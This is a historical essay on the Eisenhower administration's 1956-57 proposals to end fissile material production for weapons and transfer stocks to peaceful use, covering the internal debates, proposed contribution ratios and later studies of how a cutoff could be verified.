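Transfers were meant to shrink the stocks that the cutoff left alone. The May text allowed "national or international" stockpiles, so a country could keep its transferred plutonium in an inspected store on its own territory, as long as the material stayed out of weapons.

This part of the plan seems to have caused less trouble in Washington than the proposed limits on testing. In September 1956 Stassen told Eisenhower that it merely restated the proposal in the president's "Atoms for Peace" speech. According to the Eisenhower Library's record, Stassen and Dulles both expected those present to accept the transfer paragraph readily, but Dulles wanted the paragraph on ending tests studied again.

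By May 1957 the US government had decided that the United States would contribute 55 percent of each instalment and the Soviet Union 45 percent, "unless the Soviets insist on a 50-50 ratio". Any British contribution would be additional. Oddly, the fallback required less of the United States than the opening offer did. But the Soviet government might have found it awkward to accept the larger American share, because a government that claimed to be equal could hardly argue that it should give up less. In his memorandum, Stassen reminded Zorin that the Supreme Soviet had heard in February 1955 that the Soviet Union was abreast of the United States in producing hydrogen weapons, if not ahead.

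Stassen first wrote that, since Britain and the United States were allies, one could argue that the Soviet Union should provide half of each instalment and the two allies the other half. He then offered instead to subtract the British contribution and divide the rest equally between the United States and the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union thought the United States should contribute more because transfers were an American idea, he would accept a split of 53 percent for the United States and 47 percent for the Soviet Union. In his example of 200 kilograms, the United States would provide 106 and the Soviet Union 94.

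That example left out a British share. With an assumed British contribution of 20 kilograms, the formulas give these results:

| Formula | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half from each side | 80 kg | 100 kg | 20 kg | 200 kg |
| 50:50 after the British share | 90 kg | 90 kg | 20 kg | 200 kg |
| 53:47 after the British share | 95.4 kg | 84.6 kg | 20 kg | 200 kg |
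| 55:45 with the British share added | 110 kg | 90 kg | 20 kg | 220 kg |

Britain needed separate treatment because it had started late and had much less material. The May decisions suggested that countries might transfer only what they had above certain minimum amounts, as a "saving clause" for the British. This would have protected a small stock, but if Britain said it was below the minimum, other countries would have had to take its word or find out how much it had. The clause also did nothing about the cutoff itself, which was the main concern of Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote to Eisenhower on 3 June that a critic might say the plan would stop Britain from developing the nuclear strength it was just beginning to acquire.

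The ratios applied only to material "of comparable analysis", meaning material of similar composition. Without this condition, the United States could have contributed 106 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent and the Soviet Union 94 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. Those weights would have matched the agreed ratio, but the United States would have given up about 95 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union only about 19.

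The total size of the transfers mattered more than the choice between 53 and 55 percent. For a total of 200 kilograms, that choice would change the American contribution by 4 kilograms, which is half a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kilograms). Stassen warned Zorin that 200 kilograms was not a suggested total, and neither the May decisions nor the June paper set one. If the material were plutonium, 200 kilograms would be 25 significant quantities. The inventory difference in the later American plutonium account is twelve times as large as those 200 kilograms.

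### Fixed quantities and percentages

The American proposals used fixed quantities because nobody could check a percentage. Dulles raised this problem about conventional armaments in the April meeting, when he asked how anyone would know what a 10 percent cut amounted to without knowing how many arms the Russians had. Stassen replied that each side would provide a "blueprint" of its armaments in the third month of the agreement, and that inspectors would verify it over the rest of the first year. On 23 May he was more cautious and admitted the risk of false Soviet reports about total armaments, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

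Two days later the government dropped the percentages. According to the decisions of 25 May, no percentage based on a Soviet blueprint would be reliable until inspection covered the whole country. The two sides would negotiate lists of specific weapons instead. Stassen used the same argument against a Soviet proposal to cut armaments by 15 percent, telling Zorin that it was "not possible to know what the percentage of 15 represents".

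The argument is stronger for fissile material. The blueprints excluded nuclear weapons, so inspectors would not have had even a false declaration to start from. Suppose a country has 100 units of material, declares 80 and agrees to transfer 10 percent of its stock. It hands over 8 units instead of 10, and inspectors have no way to tell. If the treaty requires a fixed 10 units, inspectors can weigh what arrives, and the country gains nothing by lying about its total stock.

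A fixed quantity is easy to check, but it may not be fair. If one country has 100 units and another has 25, the larger stock is four times the smaller. When each gives up 10, they have 90 and 15, and the larger stock is now six times the smaller. To keep the ratio at 4:1 while removing 20 units in all, the first country would have to give up 16 and the second 4. These stock figures are illustrative and are not estimates of the American and Soviet holdings. The 1957 ratios would have had the following effect on them:

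| Units removed from each stock | Larger stock left | Smaller stock left | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 25 | 4:1 | 75 |
| 10 and 10 (50:50) | 90 | 15 | 6:1 | 75 |
| 10.6 and 9.4 (53:47) | 89.4 | 15.6 | 5.7:1 | 73.8 |
| 11 and 9 (55:45) | 89 | 16 | 5.6:1 | 73 |
| 16 and 4 (80:20) | 84 | 21 | 4:1 | 63 |

Equal contributions keep the gap between the stocks at 75 units, so the country with more material could call them fair. The other country would care more about the share of its arsenal it was losing. After a second equal instalment, it would have 5 units left against the first country's 80, too few for a third instalment.

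Transfers preserve the ratio between two stocks only if the contributions are in the same ratio. Inspectors can verify a fixed transfer without knowing the size of either stock, but negotiators need at least a rough idea of the stocks' relative size to choose a fair one. The 53:47 split would have preserved the existing balance if the United States had about 13 percent more material than the Soviet Union, and the 55:45 split if it had about 22 percent more. Burr describes the United States as far ahead by the end of the 1950s, after a huge expansion of its plants. If so, either split would probably have increased its relative lead, even though it would have contributed more than half the material.

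### What each power would keep

The proposals were meant to leave the nuclear powers with substantial arsenals. Stassen told the April meeting that he did not expect any first step to reduce American or Soviet nuclear capability very much. The decisions of 25 May limited the transfers accordingly, and a footnote was to reserve each power's "very substantial" capability. The June paper promised to leave each party "a substantial part of its nuclear weapons capability". This is a weaker assurance for a country with a small arsenal, because even a substantial part of that arsenal may not be enough to deter anyone.

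Combined with a fixed ratio, the promise would also have limited how much the country with the larger stock had to give up. Suppose one country has 100 units, the other has 25, and the second insists on keeping half of its stock. It can transfer at most 12.5 units. If both must contribute equally, the first country also stops at 12.5 and keeps 87.5. To transfer more, the two would have to negotiate a new ratio.

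The four-power paper of August provided for "equitable transfers" at fixed ratios, but it gave no figures and left the amounts for later negotiation. It also omitted the reservation about keeping a substantial capability. Under the June paper, transfers would begin immediately after the cutoff. Under the August paper, they would begin "at agreed dates", so a government could stop producing material for weapons and keep its whole existing stock while the parties argued about when transfers should start.

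## Why was Washington willing to leave existing stocks in place?

American officials were willing to leave existing stocks alone mainly because they wanted to keep their own weapons. They also had no way to check whether the Soviet Union had given up its weapons, because nobody could fully account for past production. They had other reasons for proposing a cutoff, including its effect on military spending, the spread of nuclear weapons, access to Soviet territory and world opinion. But those reasons don't explain why they exempted existing stocks, and some were arguments for giving up more of the stock.

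### What Stassen ruled out in January 1956

Stassen presented his disarmament policy to the National Security Council on 26 January 1956, five weeks before Eisenhower's letter to Bulganin. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he proposed that all future nuclear production go to peaceful purposes, perhaps two years after the Soviet Union accepted aerial inspection. The first thing he said the United States would not agree to was eliminating existing nuclear weapons. It would also refuse to stop testing, to cut its forces drastically in the next five years or so, or to sign anything it could not effectively inspect.

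Treasury Secretary George Humphrey wanted to keep the weapons because he considered American nuclear capability "our one great advantage over the Soviet Union." He said the country could not limit it while the Soviet Union had limitless conventional forces, which would overrun Western Europe. Eisenhower replied that nuclear weapons could stop such an invasion, although using them would kill millions of people. Dulles wanted the United States to remain free to use atomic weapons in a war the Soviets had started without them.

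This suggests that Washington would not have been willing to give up its nuclear weapons even with better accounting. If inspectors could have proved that neither country had any left, the Soviet Union would still have had its army, and the United States would have lost its main means of countering that army.

Dulles raised the accounting problem at the meeting and suggested a possible response other than a production cutoff. He accepted that nobody could verify how many weapons the Soviets had hidden, and asked whether inspectors could control the bombers, missiles and submarines that would deliver them. He thought this might take as few as 1,000 inspectors in the Soviet Union, compared with the 30,000 to 40,000 people in Stassen's plan. Stassen answered that a smaller system would create a false impression of security.

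Radford, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, was more worried about making an offer at all. He believed the Soviets would break any agreement when it suited them, while pressure from allies would keep the United States from withdrawing. Eisenhower said he could have written the Chiefs' objections himself, but thought they were looking too far ahead. He also said the United States was piling up armaments because it didn't know what else to do, though it knew they would never provide for its ultimate safety. He still declined to give Stassen's plan even conditional approval, but he authorised a draft speech, more work on the letter to Bulganin and step-by-step talks with the British.

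### The White House meeting of 11 September 1956

By September Stassen's proposal included a date, and Eisenhower's military advisers had to consider what would happen if production really stopped. At the meeting, Stassen formally sought only permission to begin quiet consultations, starting with the British.

Strauss said the United States must go on stockpiling fissile material for at least another two years. According to the Eisenhower Library's record, he added that the country was now making in a month what it had formerly made in a year. If he meant this literally, production had risen twelvefold, and two more years would add as much material as 24 years at the old rate. This explains why he cared so much about the date, but he didn't say which earlier year he meant, so his remark can't be converted into tons.

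Radford supported him. He said that the size of the stockpile was vital to the chances of winning a global war, and that the Chiefs would have to revise all their war plans if stockpiling stopped in the next two years. He wanted large numbers of nuclear weapons stationed around the world.

Eisenhower disapproved and said that "some other way must be found". He argued that the economy alone made an alternative necessary, citing Humphrey's grave concern about rising spending and growing foreign claims on American gold. He also emphasised the spread of nuclear weapons, saying that countries that decided to build them would be extremely difficult to stop because they would want more and more for both attack and defence.

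Eisenhower objected to further growth in the stock, and nobody at the meeting proposed giving up the existing stock. Strauss and Radford disagreed with him about how large it should be when production stopped.

Eisenhower relaxed one condition from the January plan. When Radford and Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, asked whether the Soviet Union would have to accept aerial photography before any other agreement, he said no. He still wanted aerial photography, but said other first steps should be judged on their own merits. When discussion returned to inspection, Radford warned that production and testing might move to China, and Stassen pointed out that his report had raised the question of applying the plan there.

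Radford also complained that the Chiefs couldn't plan with so much uncertainty. Eisenhower told him to assume there would be no agreement, while the United States took the lead in seeking one. He recalled that an Austrian settlement had looked hopeless a week before the Soviets accepted it. Eisenhower approved the weapons programme recorded in the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* ten days before he settled the terms for ending production, which fits this approach.

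Strauss got more time than he had asked for. The decisions of May 1957 allowed production to continue for almost three years after the September meeting, and even Stassen's faster schedule allowed more than two and a half. The delay was needed to set up inspection, which had been Strauss's other objection. Eisenhower could therefore reject the military case for more weapons and still leave Strauss time to produce the material for them.

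### Gullion's paper and the question of disclosure

According to Burr's summary of the 5 December 1956 position paper, Gullion argued that a cutoff would serve American security by checking Soviet weapons development before it reached a "dangerous peak". He thought the Soviet Union would also use the extra time that Strauss and Radford had treated as an American advantage. He added that a cutoff would prevent nuclear weapons from spreading "in unpredictable circumstances".

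Washington still had to decide what counted as effective international inspection and how to tell which states had enough military potential to need it. Britain's approval was essential, and Gullion thought it might depend on compensation in "weapons stocks". If he meant American stocks, a large exempt stockpile would also have given Washington something to offer Britain.

His open question about past stockpiles was awkward for the United States, because disclosure and verification would each have caused a problem:

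- If both governments only disclosed their stocks, the Soviet Union would learn the size of the American stockpile, while the United States would receive a Soviet figure it couldn't trust.
- If inspectors tried to verify the figures, both governments would have to open their weapons programmes, and the result would still have a large margin of error.

Leaving past stocks out avoided both problems, which may have made the exemption more attractive to officials who wanted to protect American secrets. The following April, Strauss hesitated to reveal even how long material spent in the pipeline, which is some evidence for this. But Burr's summary doesn't attribute this motive to Gullion, and secrecy probably mattered less than the wish to keep the weapons.

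### How well each reason explains the exemption

Officials had discussed the accounting problem in private since January 1955, so it was not an excuse invented for the negotiations. It explains why the United States would not promise to eliminate nuclear weapons, but not why the transfers had to be small. The United States could have offered a large fixed amount, which inspectors could check without knowing the total stock.

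A stronger version of the argument treats the uncertainty itself as a reason to keep a large stock. If two countries promised to give up all their weapons and one secretly kept 50, it would have a nuclear monopoly. If both had openly kept 1,000, the same 50 hidden weapons would give it an advantage of only 5 percent. General Loper's 1955 warning that calling for elimination would endanger the free nations fits this reasoning. The argument justifies keeping a substantial stock on both sides, but not necessarily one as large as the United States had or was planning to build.

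The wish to keep the American lead explains more. Humphrey and Radford both valued the lead, and Radford told the January meeting that American military strength was the only reason the atmosphere for negotiations was relatively favourable. But the officials who cared most about the lead did not want a cutoff. Strauss and Radford wanted enough weapons to carry out particular war plans, and a favourable ratio would not have supplied the air defence weapons they said were missing. Stassen cared less about the ratio because he expected that, without an agreement, both countries would become able to annihilate each other.

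#### Fourth countries

By the spring of 1957, Stassen was defending the proposal mainly as a way to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. In the State Department's record of the 20 April meeting, he listed four American objectives that he attributed to Dulles: to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, reduce the danger of surprise attack, begin opening up the Soviet Union, and prepare for later political negotiations. He said the important thing was to get the fourth countries to sign the treaty and stay out of weapons production.

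Strauss doubted that a cutoff would achieve this. He said France and any number of other countries could quickly build an old-fashioned gun-type bomb, without testing it, if they had the material. Such a bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another, which is simpler than compressing the material with explosives. Stassen replied that a small stock of "bathtub-type weapons" would not be worth the risk of detection. He also expected other countries not to build nuclear weapons if France and Germany didn't. Dulles thought progress on the fourth-country problem would justify some risk even without a substantial disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union.

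Strauss was right that a test ban alone could not stop a country from building a simple bomb. A cutoff was more useful because it would have denied such a country newly made material, as long as inspectors could find secret plants. But countries without weapons also had to agree to the cutoff, and exempting existing stocks made that harder because they would give up the chance to build a first weapon while three other countries kept the weapons they had.

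Stassen recognised this difficulty. On 23 May he told the National Security Council that France would begin making nuclear weapons within two months unless the three nuclear powers reached an agreement, and that Germany would probably follow. According to the State Department's record, Eisenhower then questioned why a disarmament plan should include an agreement on the use of nuclear weapons. Stassen replied that the three powers needed to show restraint themselves if they were asking everyone else to give up making the weapons. The fourth-country problem was therefore a good reason to stop production, and also a reason to put some limit on existing weapons.

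#### Access to Soviet territory

Washington valued inspection for more than enforcing the cutoff. In January 1956 Stassen ruled out any disarmament agreement unless the Soviet bloc was "opened up", and said it was better to have no agreement than to leave the United States open to surprise attack. In May 1957 he told the council that the great question for the Soviet leaders was whether their regime could survive even a modest opening. He also reported that they feared an international agency might take over their atomic economy.

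American officials expected the exchange of access to favour the United States, since its territory was already much more open than the Soviet Union's. Stassen's first inspection areas included Alaska and parts of western Canada and the western United States, and he did not want to open the American heartland until the Soviets opened theirs.

The desire for intelligence helps explain why the United States wanted an inspected cutoff, but not why it exempted existing stocks. To count those stocks, inspectors would have needed access to even more of the Soviet Union, including weapons depots and old production records. The United States would have had to open its own depots and records to Soviet inspectors in return. It might have accepted that exchange if intelligence had been its overriding purpose, but it preferred to leave the weapons uncounted on both sides.

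#### World opinion

Dulles told the January 1956 meeting that disarmament proposals were "probably an operation in public relations", and that the United States would be isolated if it didn't seem to strive for disarmament. Stassen answered that the best propaganda would come from proposals the government was prepared to carry out. Eisenhower wanted proposals that would appeal to the public, but he also said the United States had to find something that would work.

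The exemption made the proposal less useful as propaganda. In the same discussion, Dulles predicted that people around the world would not see Stassen's plan as an honest effort to reduce armaments or lessen the horrors of atomic war, because it didn't reach what they regarded as the heart of the problem. A government concerned only with public relations could have offered to abolish all nuclear weapons on terms it knew the Soviet Union would refuse. American officials gave up some public appeal because they wanted terms they could live with if Moscow accepted.

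Eisenhower's concern about cost also seems to have been real. In May 1957 he told the council that Humphrey was sending him a message every day or so about the government's financial problems, and he spoke of the absolute necessity of halting the arms race. But a cutoff might have saved less than he hoped, because plants could go on producing fissile material for non-weapons uses and the government would have had to help pay for inspection. The financial case for keeping the existing weapons was clearer, because the United States had already paid for them.

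### The ratio that a cutoff would have fixed

The American lead over the Soviet Union was large in the late 1950s, but its size depends on what one counts. The United States has since declassified its warhead totals, while Soviet and British figures are outside estimates and much less certain. In round numbers, the year-end totals were approximately as follows:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | American–Soviet ratio |
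| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | 3,700 | 400 | 15 | 9:1 |
| 1957 | 5,500 | 650 | 20 | 8:1 |
| 1959 | 12,300 | 1,050 | 25 | 12:1 |

These warhead totals are only a rough guide to the effect of a cutoff, because a cutoff would have limited fissile material rather than warheads. Two countries with the same amount of plutonium could have very different numbers of warheads, especially if one made many small battlefield weapons. The totals do not show the ratio of American to Soviet fissile material in 1957 or 1959.

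American production was growing quickly. Burr cites an estimate that fissile material output in 1960 was enough for more than 7,000 nuclear weapons a year, roughly fifty times the 1950–51 figure of about 140. The weight of material produced may have grown less than that, because designers had learned to use less of it in each weapon.

Officials gave very different figures for the American lead. In the 1960 debate on reviving the cutoff, Secretary of State Christian Herter claimed a stockpile advantage of ten to one. The following year, the Joint Chiefs estimated that a cutoff in July 1963 would leave the United States with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union. Herter's figure is close to modern estimates of the warhead ratio at the time, so he and the Chiefs may have been counting different things. The Chiefs may also have expected the Soviet Union to catch up quickly.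 Neither estimate shows what Eisenhower's advisers believed in 1956. At the September meeting that year, Radford and Strauss based their arguments on American military needs and gave no ratio.

Whether a delay widens the ratio depends on the rates of production as well as the existing stocks. Let *A* and *B* be the American and Soviet stocks, and *a* and *b* the amounts the two countries add each year. If those rates stay constant, the ratio after *t* years is:

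ratio = (*A* + *a* × *t*) / (*B* + *b* × *t*)

The ratio rises only if *a*/*b* is greater than *A*/*B*, meaning that the leader must outproduce its rival by a larger factor than its stock already exceeds the rival's. For example, if one country has 100 units and the other has 25, the ratio is 4:1. If the first then makes 30 units a year and the second makes 10, after two years they have 160 and 45, and the ratio has fallen to about 3.6:1. The leader's absolute advantage has still grown, from 75 units to 115.

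The delay would have widened the ratio of American to Soviet warheads. Between the end of 1957 and the end of 1959, the United States added about 6,800 warheads and the Soviet Union about 400, a ratio of 17 to 1. That was about twice the ratio of their stockpiles at the end of 1957. The delay may also have widened the ratio of fissile material, but only if the ratio of American to Soviet production was higher than the ratio of existing stocks.

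These figures support Strauss's view that time favoured the United States, if the aim was a larger relative lead. They also support Gullion's concern about the Soviet build-up, since the Soviet total rose by about 60 percent in the same two years. Gullion probably had the better argument if the aim was to defend American cities. Another 400 Soviet warheads could do enormous damage however many the United States had added, and a cutoff in 1959 would have exempted the material in them.

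## How could a cutoff be verified when the existing stock was unknown?

Inspectors could have checked a cutoff without knowing how much fissile material either country already had. They would have needed to account for what the plants made after the cutoff date and to look for undeclared plants. Proving that a country had no nuclear weapons would have been much harder. Eisenhower later told his advisers that the United States would not be too badly off if it could really eliminate all atomic weapons, but that this would take "the most extreme and comprehensive inspection system", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*.

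The uncounted stock still made inspection harder, because a government could claim that newly made material was old. It also affected how much cheating the other side could tolerate.

### Where inspectors would have gone

For plutonium, inspectors would have started at the reactors. They could count the fuel elements going in and coming out, and record how much heat the reactor produced. A reactor running on natural uranium makes very roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so inspectors could use the heat record to check the operator's figures. Operators can first measure the plutonium directly at the reprocessing plant. It is also easiest to steal there, because it has been separated from the intensely radioactive waste that protected it.

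The United States made its first specific public proposal for verifying a cutoff in June 1964. Burr summarises what it would have required at each type of site. The last column gives some obvious ways to cheat:

| Site | Inspection under the 1964 plan | A way to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared reactors | IAEA inspection or something similar | Irradiate extra uranium and leave it out of the records |
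| Reprocessing plants | Close monitoring and complete access | Overstate the plutonium lost in waste |
| Uranium enrichment plants | Measurements from outside, including electricity use, uranium entering and declared product | Misstate how much uranium-235 remains in the waste |
| Undeclared sites | A limited number of inspections | Build more hidden sites than inspectors may visit |

Clare Timberlake, an American ambassador, said the plan was meant to avoid "excess intrusion". Staying outside the enrichment plants would also have protected their technology, but it made the calculation depend heavily on the depleted uranium left over, which engineers call tails. If *F* is the weight of uranium fed into the plant and the *x* terms are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, then:

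product = *F* × (*x* feed − *x* tails) / (*x* product − *x* tails)

1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contain about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If the tails left after enrichment contain 0.3 percent uranium-235, the plant can make about 4.6 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium. If they contain 0.2 percent, it can make about 5.7 kilograms. A government that ran its plant at 0.2 percent and declared 0.3 percent could keep more than a kilogram of undeclared enriched uranium from every ton of feed. Extracting the extra uranium-235 takes more electricity, so measuring the plant's power use was a useful check.

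Plants that kept running would also have needed an opening inventory on the cutoff date, including the material stuck in their pipes and equipment. A government could have understated this amount and recovered the difference later. Farley suggested in 1958 that production could stop altogether and existing stocks could supply peaceful uses, which would have made verification easier. Burr reports that the Atomic Energy Commission objected because it expected most American plants would have to keep operating for peaceful uses.

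Inspectors also had to find a loss soon enough for other governments to respond. Markin explains in *Basic Concepts of Materials Accounting* that accounting deters diversion through the threat of detection. That threat is weaker if the plant takes stock only once a year. The IAEA later made "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities its formal objective, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

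### Stassen's "comparatively simple" system

In his memorandum to Zorin, Stassen said that "a comparatively simple inspection system" could account for material accurately enough to be reliable. He promised that it would not amount to "management control of the entire atomic economies" of the two countries, which addressed the Soviets' fear that an international agency would take over their industry. He left the design to technical experts.

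The system would cover known sites and the stockpiles of new material. Inspectors could monitor a secret plant only after somebody had found it, and Stassen did not explain how they would search for one.

He did have some technical work to draw on. According to the Eisenhower Library's record of the September 1956 White House meeting, he described the inspection methods, the scientific instruments and the task groups that had studied the problem. But Melman noted in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) that the government had never published the task forces' reports, so outside scientists couldn't check whether they supported his confidence.

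Later American proposals addressed Strauss's objection to the schedule. It was harder to answer Radford's doubt that a reliable system would ever be practical, and even perfect inspection of Soviet plants would have missed the production in China that he warned about. Stassen and Strauss may also have been getting different advice. A document in ICAAD's collection describes them as following different groups of scientists in the related argument over a nuclear test ban.

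Melman, a professor at Columbia University who led a study of disarmament inspection, thought critics were wrong to demand perfection. He called a system workable if it made evasion extremely difficult. Inspectors could use several methods with different weaknesses, and an evader would have to defeat them at many points at the same time. His group, which used only public information, focused on large missiles. It estimated that making 200 to 400 of them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years, which would be hard to hide.

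Melman's argument is convincing for missiles but less so for a bomb made from exempt plutonium, since a government that already has the plutonium doesn't need a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. It would still have to hide the work of making the bomb, but that takes much less industry.

### The Coolidge study

Charles Coolidge directed a joint State and Defense Department study of disarmament that reported in January 1960. One of its annexes may have been among the first studies of how to verify a cutoff. As Burr summarises it, inspectors would combine material balances with physical controls and surveillance of the production process. According to the annex, they would have a good chance of detecting diversion of more than 1 percent of a plant's annual production, but a poor chance of detecting less, because smaller amounts would be hard to distinguish from the plant's normal variations.

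The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge alone would have needed nearly 370 people to monitor it and establish "a reasonable basis for suspicion" that somebody had diverted 0.5 percent. This was a low standard of proof, and governments would still have argued over whether the plant had made a mistake. The annex also cited an estimate that a worldwide system would need 13,000 people by 1968, including 3,000 scientists and technicians.

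It described several ways around the system:

- A government could build a secret enrichment plant. The new centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, would be "easier to conceal" than diffusion plants.
- It could use reactors meant for propulsion, such as those in submarines, to make plutonium secretly.
- It could deliberately make production erratic. If a plant's monthly losses normally vary by 1 kilogram, a loss of 5 kilograms stands out, but it doesn't if the manager has made them vary by 10.

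The centrifuge was the most serious of these in the long run. A gaseous diffusion plant is an enormous building that uses as much electricity as a city, while a modern centrifuge plant does the same enrichment with a few percent of the power. Inspectors looking for large power lines or waste heat could easily miss a centrifuge plant.

The study's main text, which Gates enclosed in *Letter From Gates to Herter*, was more pessimistic than its annex. Coolidge concluded that inspecting even the disclosed plants appeared practicable only if inspectors could share in managing them. Stassen had assured Zorin that the United States did not want anything that intrusive. Coolidge hoped further study would find a simpler method.

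He also worried about the plutonium that power reactors would produce if the Soviet Union built many of them. This became a larger problem as reactors grew. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* puts the output of a typical 1,000-megawatt American power reactor at about 250 kilograms of plutonium-239 a year, or about 31 significant quantities. A country with ten such reactors would make more than 300 significant quantities a year, even with no weapons plants.

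But Coolidge's "controlling reason" for opposing a cutoff was that the United States might need its full production for the next few years, not that a cutoff would be hard to inspect. He also called a cutoff the most promising of the proposals to limit nuclear weapons and wanted a prompt study of whether it would benefit the United States.

### The Perkins panel

A panel chaired by James Perkins studied the cutoff again in 1961 and was much more optimistic. According to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff*, inspecting the Soviet Union would take about 450 technical staff, 350 of them in the country, and cost about $10 million a year. The panel had "a high level of confidence" that with that inspection, Soviet evasion could not exceed about 2 percent a year of the country's 1963 stockpile, which it considered a relatively small military risk. General Loper, a member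 of the panel, had warned Dulles in 1955 that no plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. He could accept both conclusions because a cutoff did not require anyone to prove that the old weapons were gone.

The panel's confidence depended on inspectors being able to enter suspected secret sites as well as declared plants, and to make some inspections that the Soviet Union could not refuse. Inspectors would also need the support of a strong American intelligence effort. Intelligence agencies could, for instance, look for krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel. Burr notes the panel's concern that mutual access could compromise American production technology, even though it would improve American intelligence.

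The two studies' staff estimates seem far apart, partly because they counted different things. The Coolidge annex put nearly 370 people at a single American plant, while the panel put 350 in the whole Soviet Union. The panel thought that adding the United States and Britain would roughly triple its figures, to about 1,350 technical staff. The comparable number in the annex is its 3,000 scientists and technicians for the whole world, not its total staff of 13,000.

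The annex measured cheating as a percentage of annual production at declared plants, while the panel measured it as a percentage of the entire stockpile and seems to have included secret plants. Two percent of a stockpile can be much more than 1 percent of a year's production, so the panel accepted a larger possible violation.

### What the uncounted stock changed

Suppose a country has 20 tons of plutonium when the cutoff begins. It continues to make 5 tons a year, all of it supposedly for peaceful uses. These figures are invented, but they show what the two thresholds would allow:

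| | 1 percent of annual output | 2 percent of the initial stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverted each year | 50 kg | 400 kg |
| Diverted over ten years | 500 kg | 4 tons |
| Significant quantities after ten years | About 62 | 500 |
| Share of ten years' production | 1 percent | 8 percent |

The number of weapons could be higher. Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) write that every nuclear weapon contains at least a few kilograms of fissile material. A good designer who needed only 4 kilograms of plutonium per weapon could make 125 weapons from the 500 kilograms.

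Even so, the cutoff would have prevented 92 percent of the increase. Without it, the country could have put 50 more tons into weapons over those ten years, while cheating at the higher rate would have given it 4 tons. This is the best argument for accepting imperfect inspection, provided that the other country can tolerate those 4 tons.

#### New material passed off as old

Suppose inspectors find 50 kilograms of plutonium in a weapons factory. Under the American proposals, they would have no complete list of the country's material to check it against. The government could say that the metal came from an old bomb and was waiting to be refabricated, which would be legal.

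Once new plutonium reached the weapons factories, it could be hidden in a much larger legal supply, so inspectors would have to catch most violations at the production plants or as the plutonium left them. Refabrication made hiding it easier because it gave a government a good reason to keep the weapons factories open and move plutonium around.

#### Hidden old material

A government might not need to cheat at its plants if it hid material it already had. If the country in the example concealed 2 percent of its original 20 tons, it would have 400 kilograms on the first day, an amount that would take eight years to divert at the lower rate. Inspectors would find no suspicious reactor, and the plants' accounts after the cutoff could be accurate.

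A country allowed to keep its nuclear weapons could hide a reserve of fissile material without necessarily breaking the cutoff. The reserve would break the rule in the May 1957 decisions that material outside weapons must go to non-weapons uses, but inspectors could not enforce that rule without knowing the material existed. A hidden reserve would also make the promised transfers less meaningful, since a country could hand over the agreed quantity and still have more than its rivals thought.

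The problem was worse for countries that were supposed to have no weapons. A government with a reactor running before the cutoff could understate its past production, sign the treaty and later build a bomb from the plutonium it had hidden. Hiding 8 kilograms could matter more for such a country than hiding 400 kilograms would for a nuclear power.

#### The size of a violation

The same violation becomes more dangerous as the permitted stock gets smaller. In the example, the amounts diverted over ten years would compare with the openly held stock as follows:

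| Stock openly kept | 500 kg hidden | 4 tons hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tons | 2.5 percent extra | 20 percent extra |
| 5 tons | 10 percent extra | 80 percent extra |
| 1 ton | 50 percent extra | 400 percent extra |
| None | A secret arsenal | A large secret arsenal |

Coolidge made the same argument about missiles. In the text that Gates enclosed, he wrote that a few hidden missiles might not be dangerous when both sides had many, but could be very dangerous when they had few. He thought that if the United States had given up its own missiles, fewer than 100 hidden ones with powerful warheads would put it at the Soviet Union's mercy.

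A large exempt stock made a cutoff safer to accept, because each side could tolerate some cheating, but it also made later disarmament harder. The Perkins panel studied a cutoff by itself. According to the US State Department's text, the panel said that anyone linking a cutoff to stockpile reductions should examine the question again. The American proposals of 1957 included such reductions. Transferring 200 kilograms, the amount in Stassen's example, would hardly have changed how much cheating each side could tolerate, but transfers large enough to matter would have required better inspection than the cutoff did.

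### Dating the material

Scientists now have ways to reduce some of these uncertainties. They can estimate when somebody last purified a sample of plutonium from the decay products that have built up in it since. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If purification removed all the americium, then after *t* years:

americium-241 atoms / plutonium-241 atoms ≈ 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

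Two years after separation, plutonium contains about 10 americium atoms for every 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms, and after ten years it contains about 62. Plutonium that a government claims to have separated long before the cutoff should therefore contain plenty of americium, and inspectors have reason to question the claim if it contains almost none.

Dating uranium requires more sensitive instruments. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years, so after ten years there are only about 28 thorium atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234. Laboratories can still measure this small amount, and under good conditions can date a well-purified sample to within months.

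These tests would help detect new material disguised as old, but refabrication is again a problem. Weapons makers may purify old plutonium to remove the americium, which emits radiation that makes the metal harder to handle. The test would then date the plutonium from its purification, so plutonium made in the 1950s and purified last year would look the same as plutonium made last year. A treaty could require governments to let inspectors date material before weapons makers purified it, though this would bring inspectors much closer to the weapons.

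Mixing old and new plutonium can also give a misleading age. If a government combined new plutonium with ten-year-old plutonium containing the same amount of plutonium-241, the mixture would appear to be about five and a half years old. Chemists can sometimes detect mixing by comparing several pairs of isotopes, because each pair may give a different age.

Governments are also reluctant to give inspectors samples from weapons, since the composition may be secret. In 2000 American laboratories showed Russian specialists equipment that measured plutonium inside a closed container and tested, among other things, whether it was last purified before a chosen date. The equipment hid the measurements and displayed only whether the object had passed. A system like this could check the age of a weapon component without revealing its design, but both sides would have to trust the equipment. The system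 also couldn't date plutonium that a government never brought to the inspectors.

### Reconstructing past production

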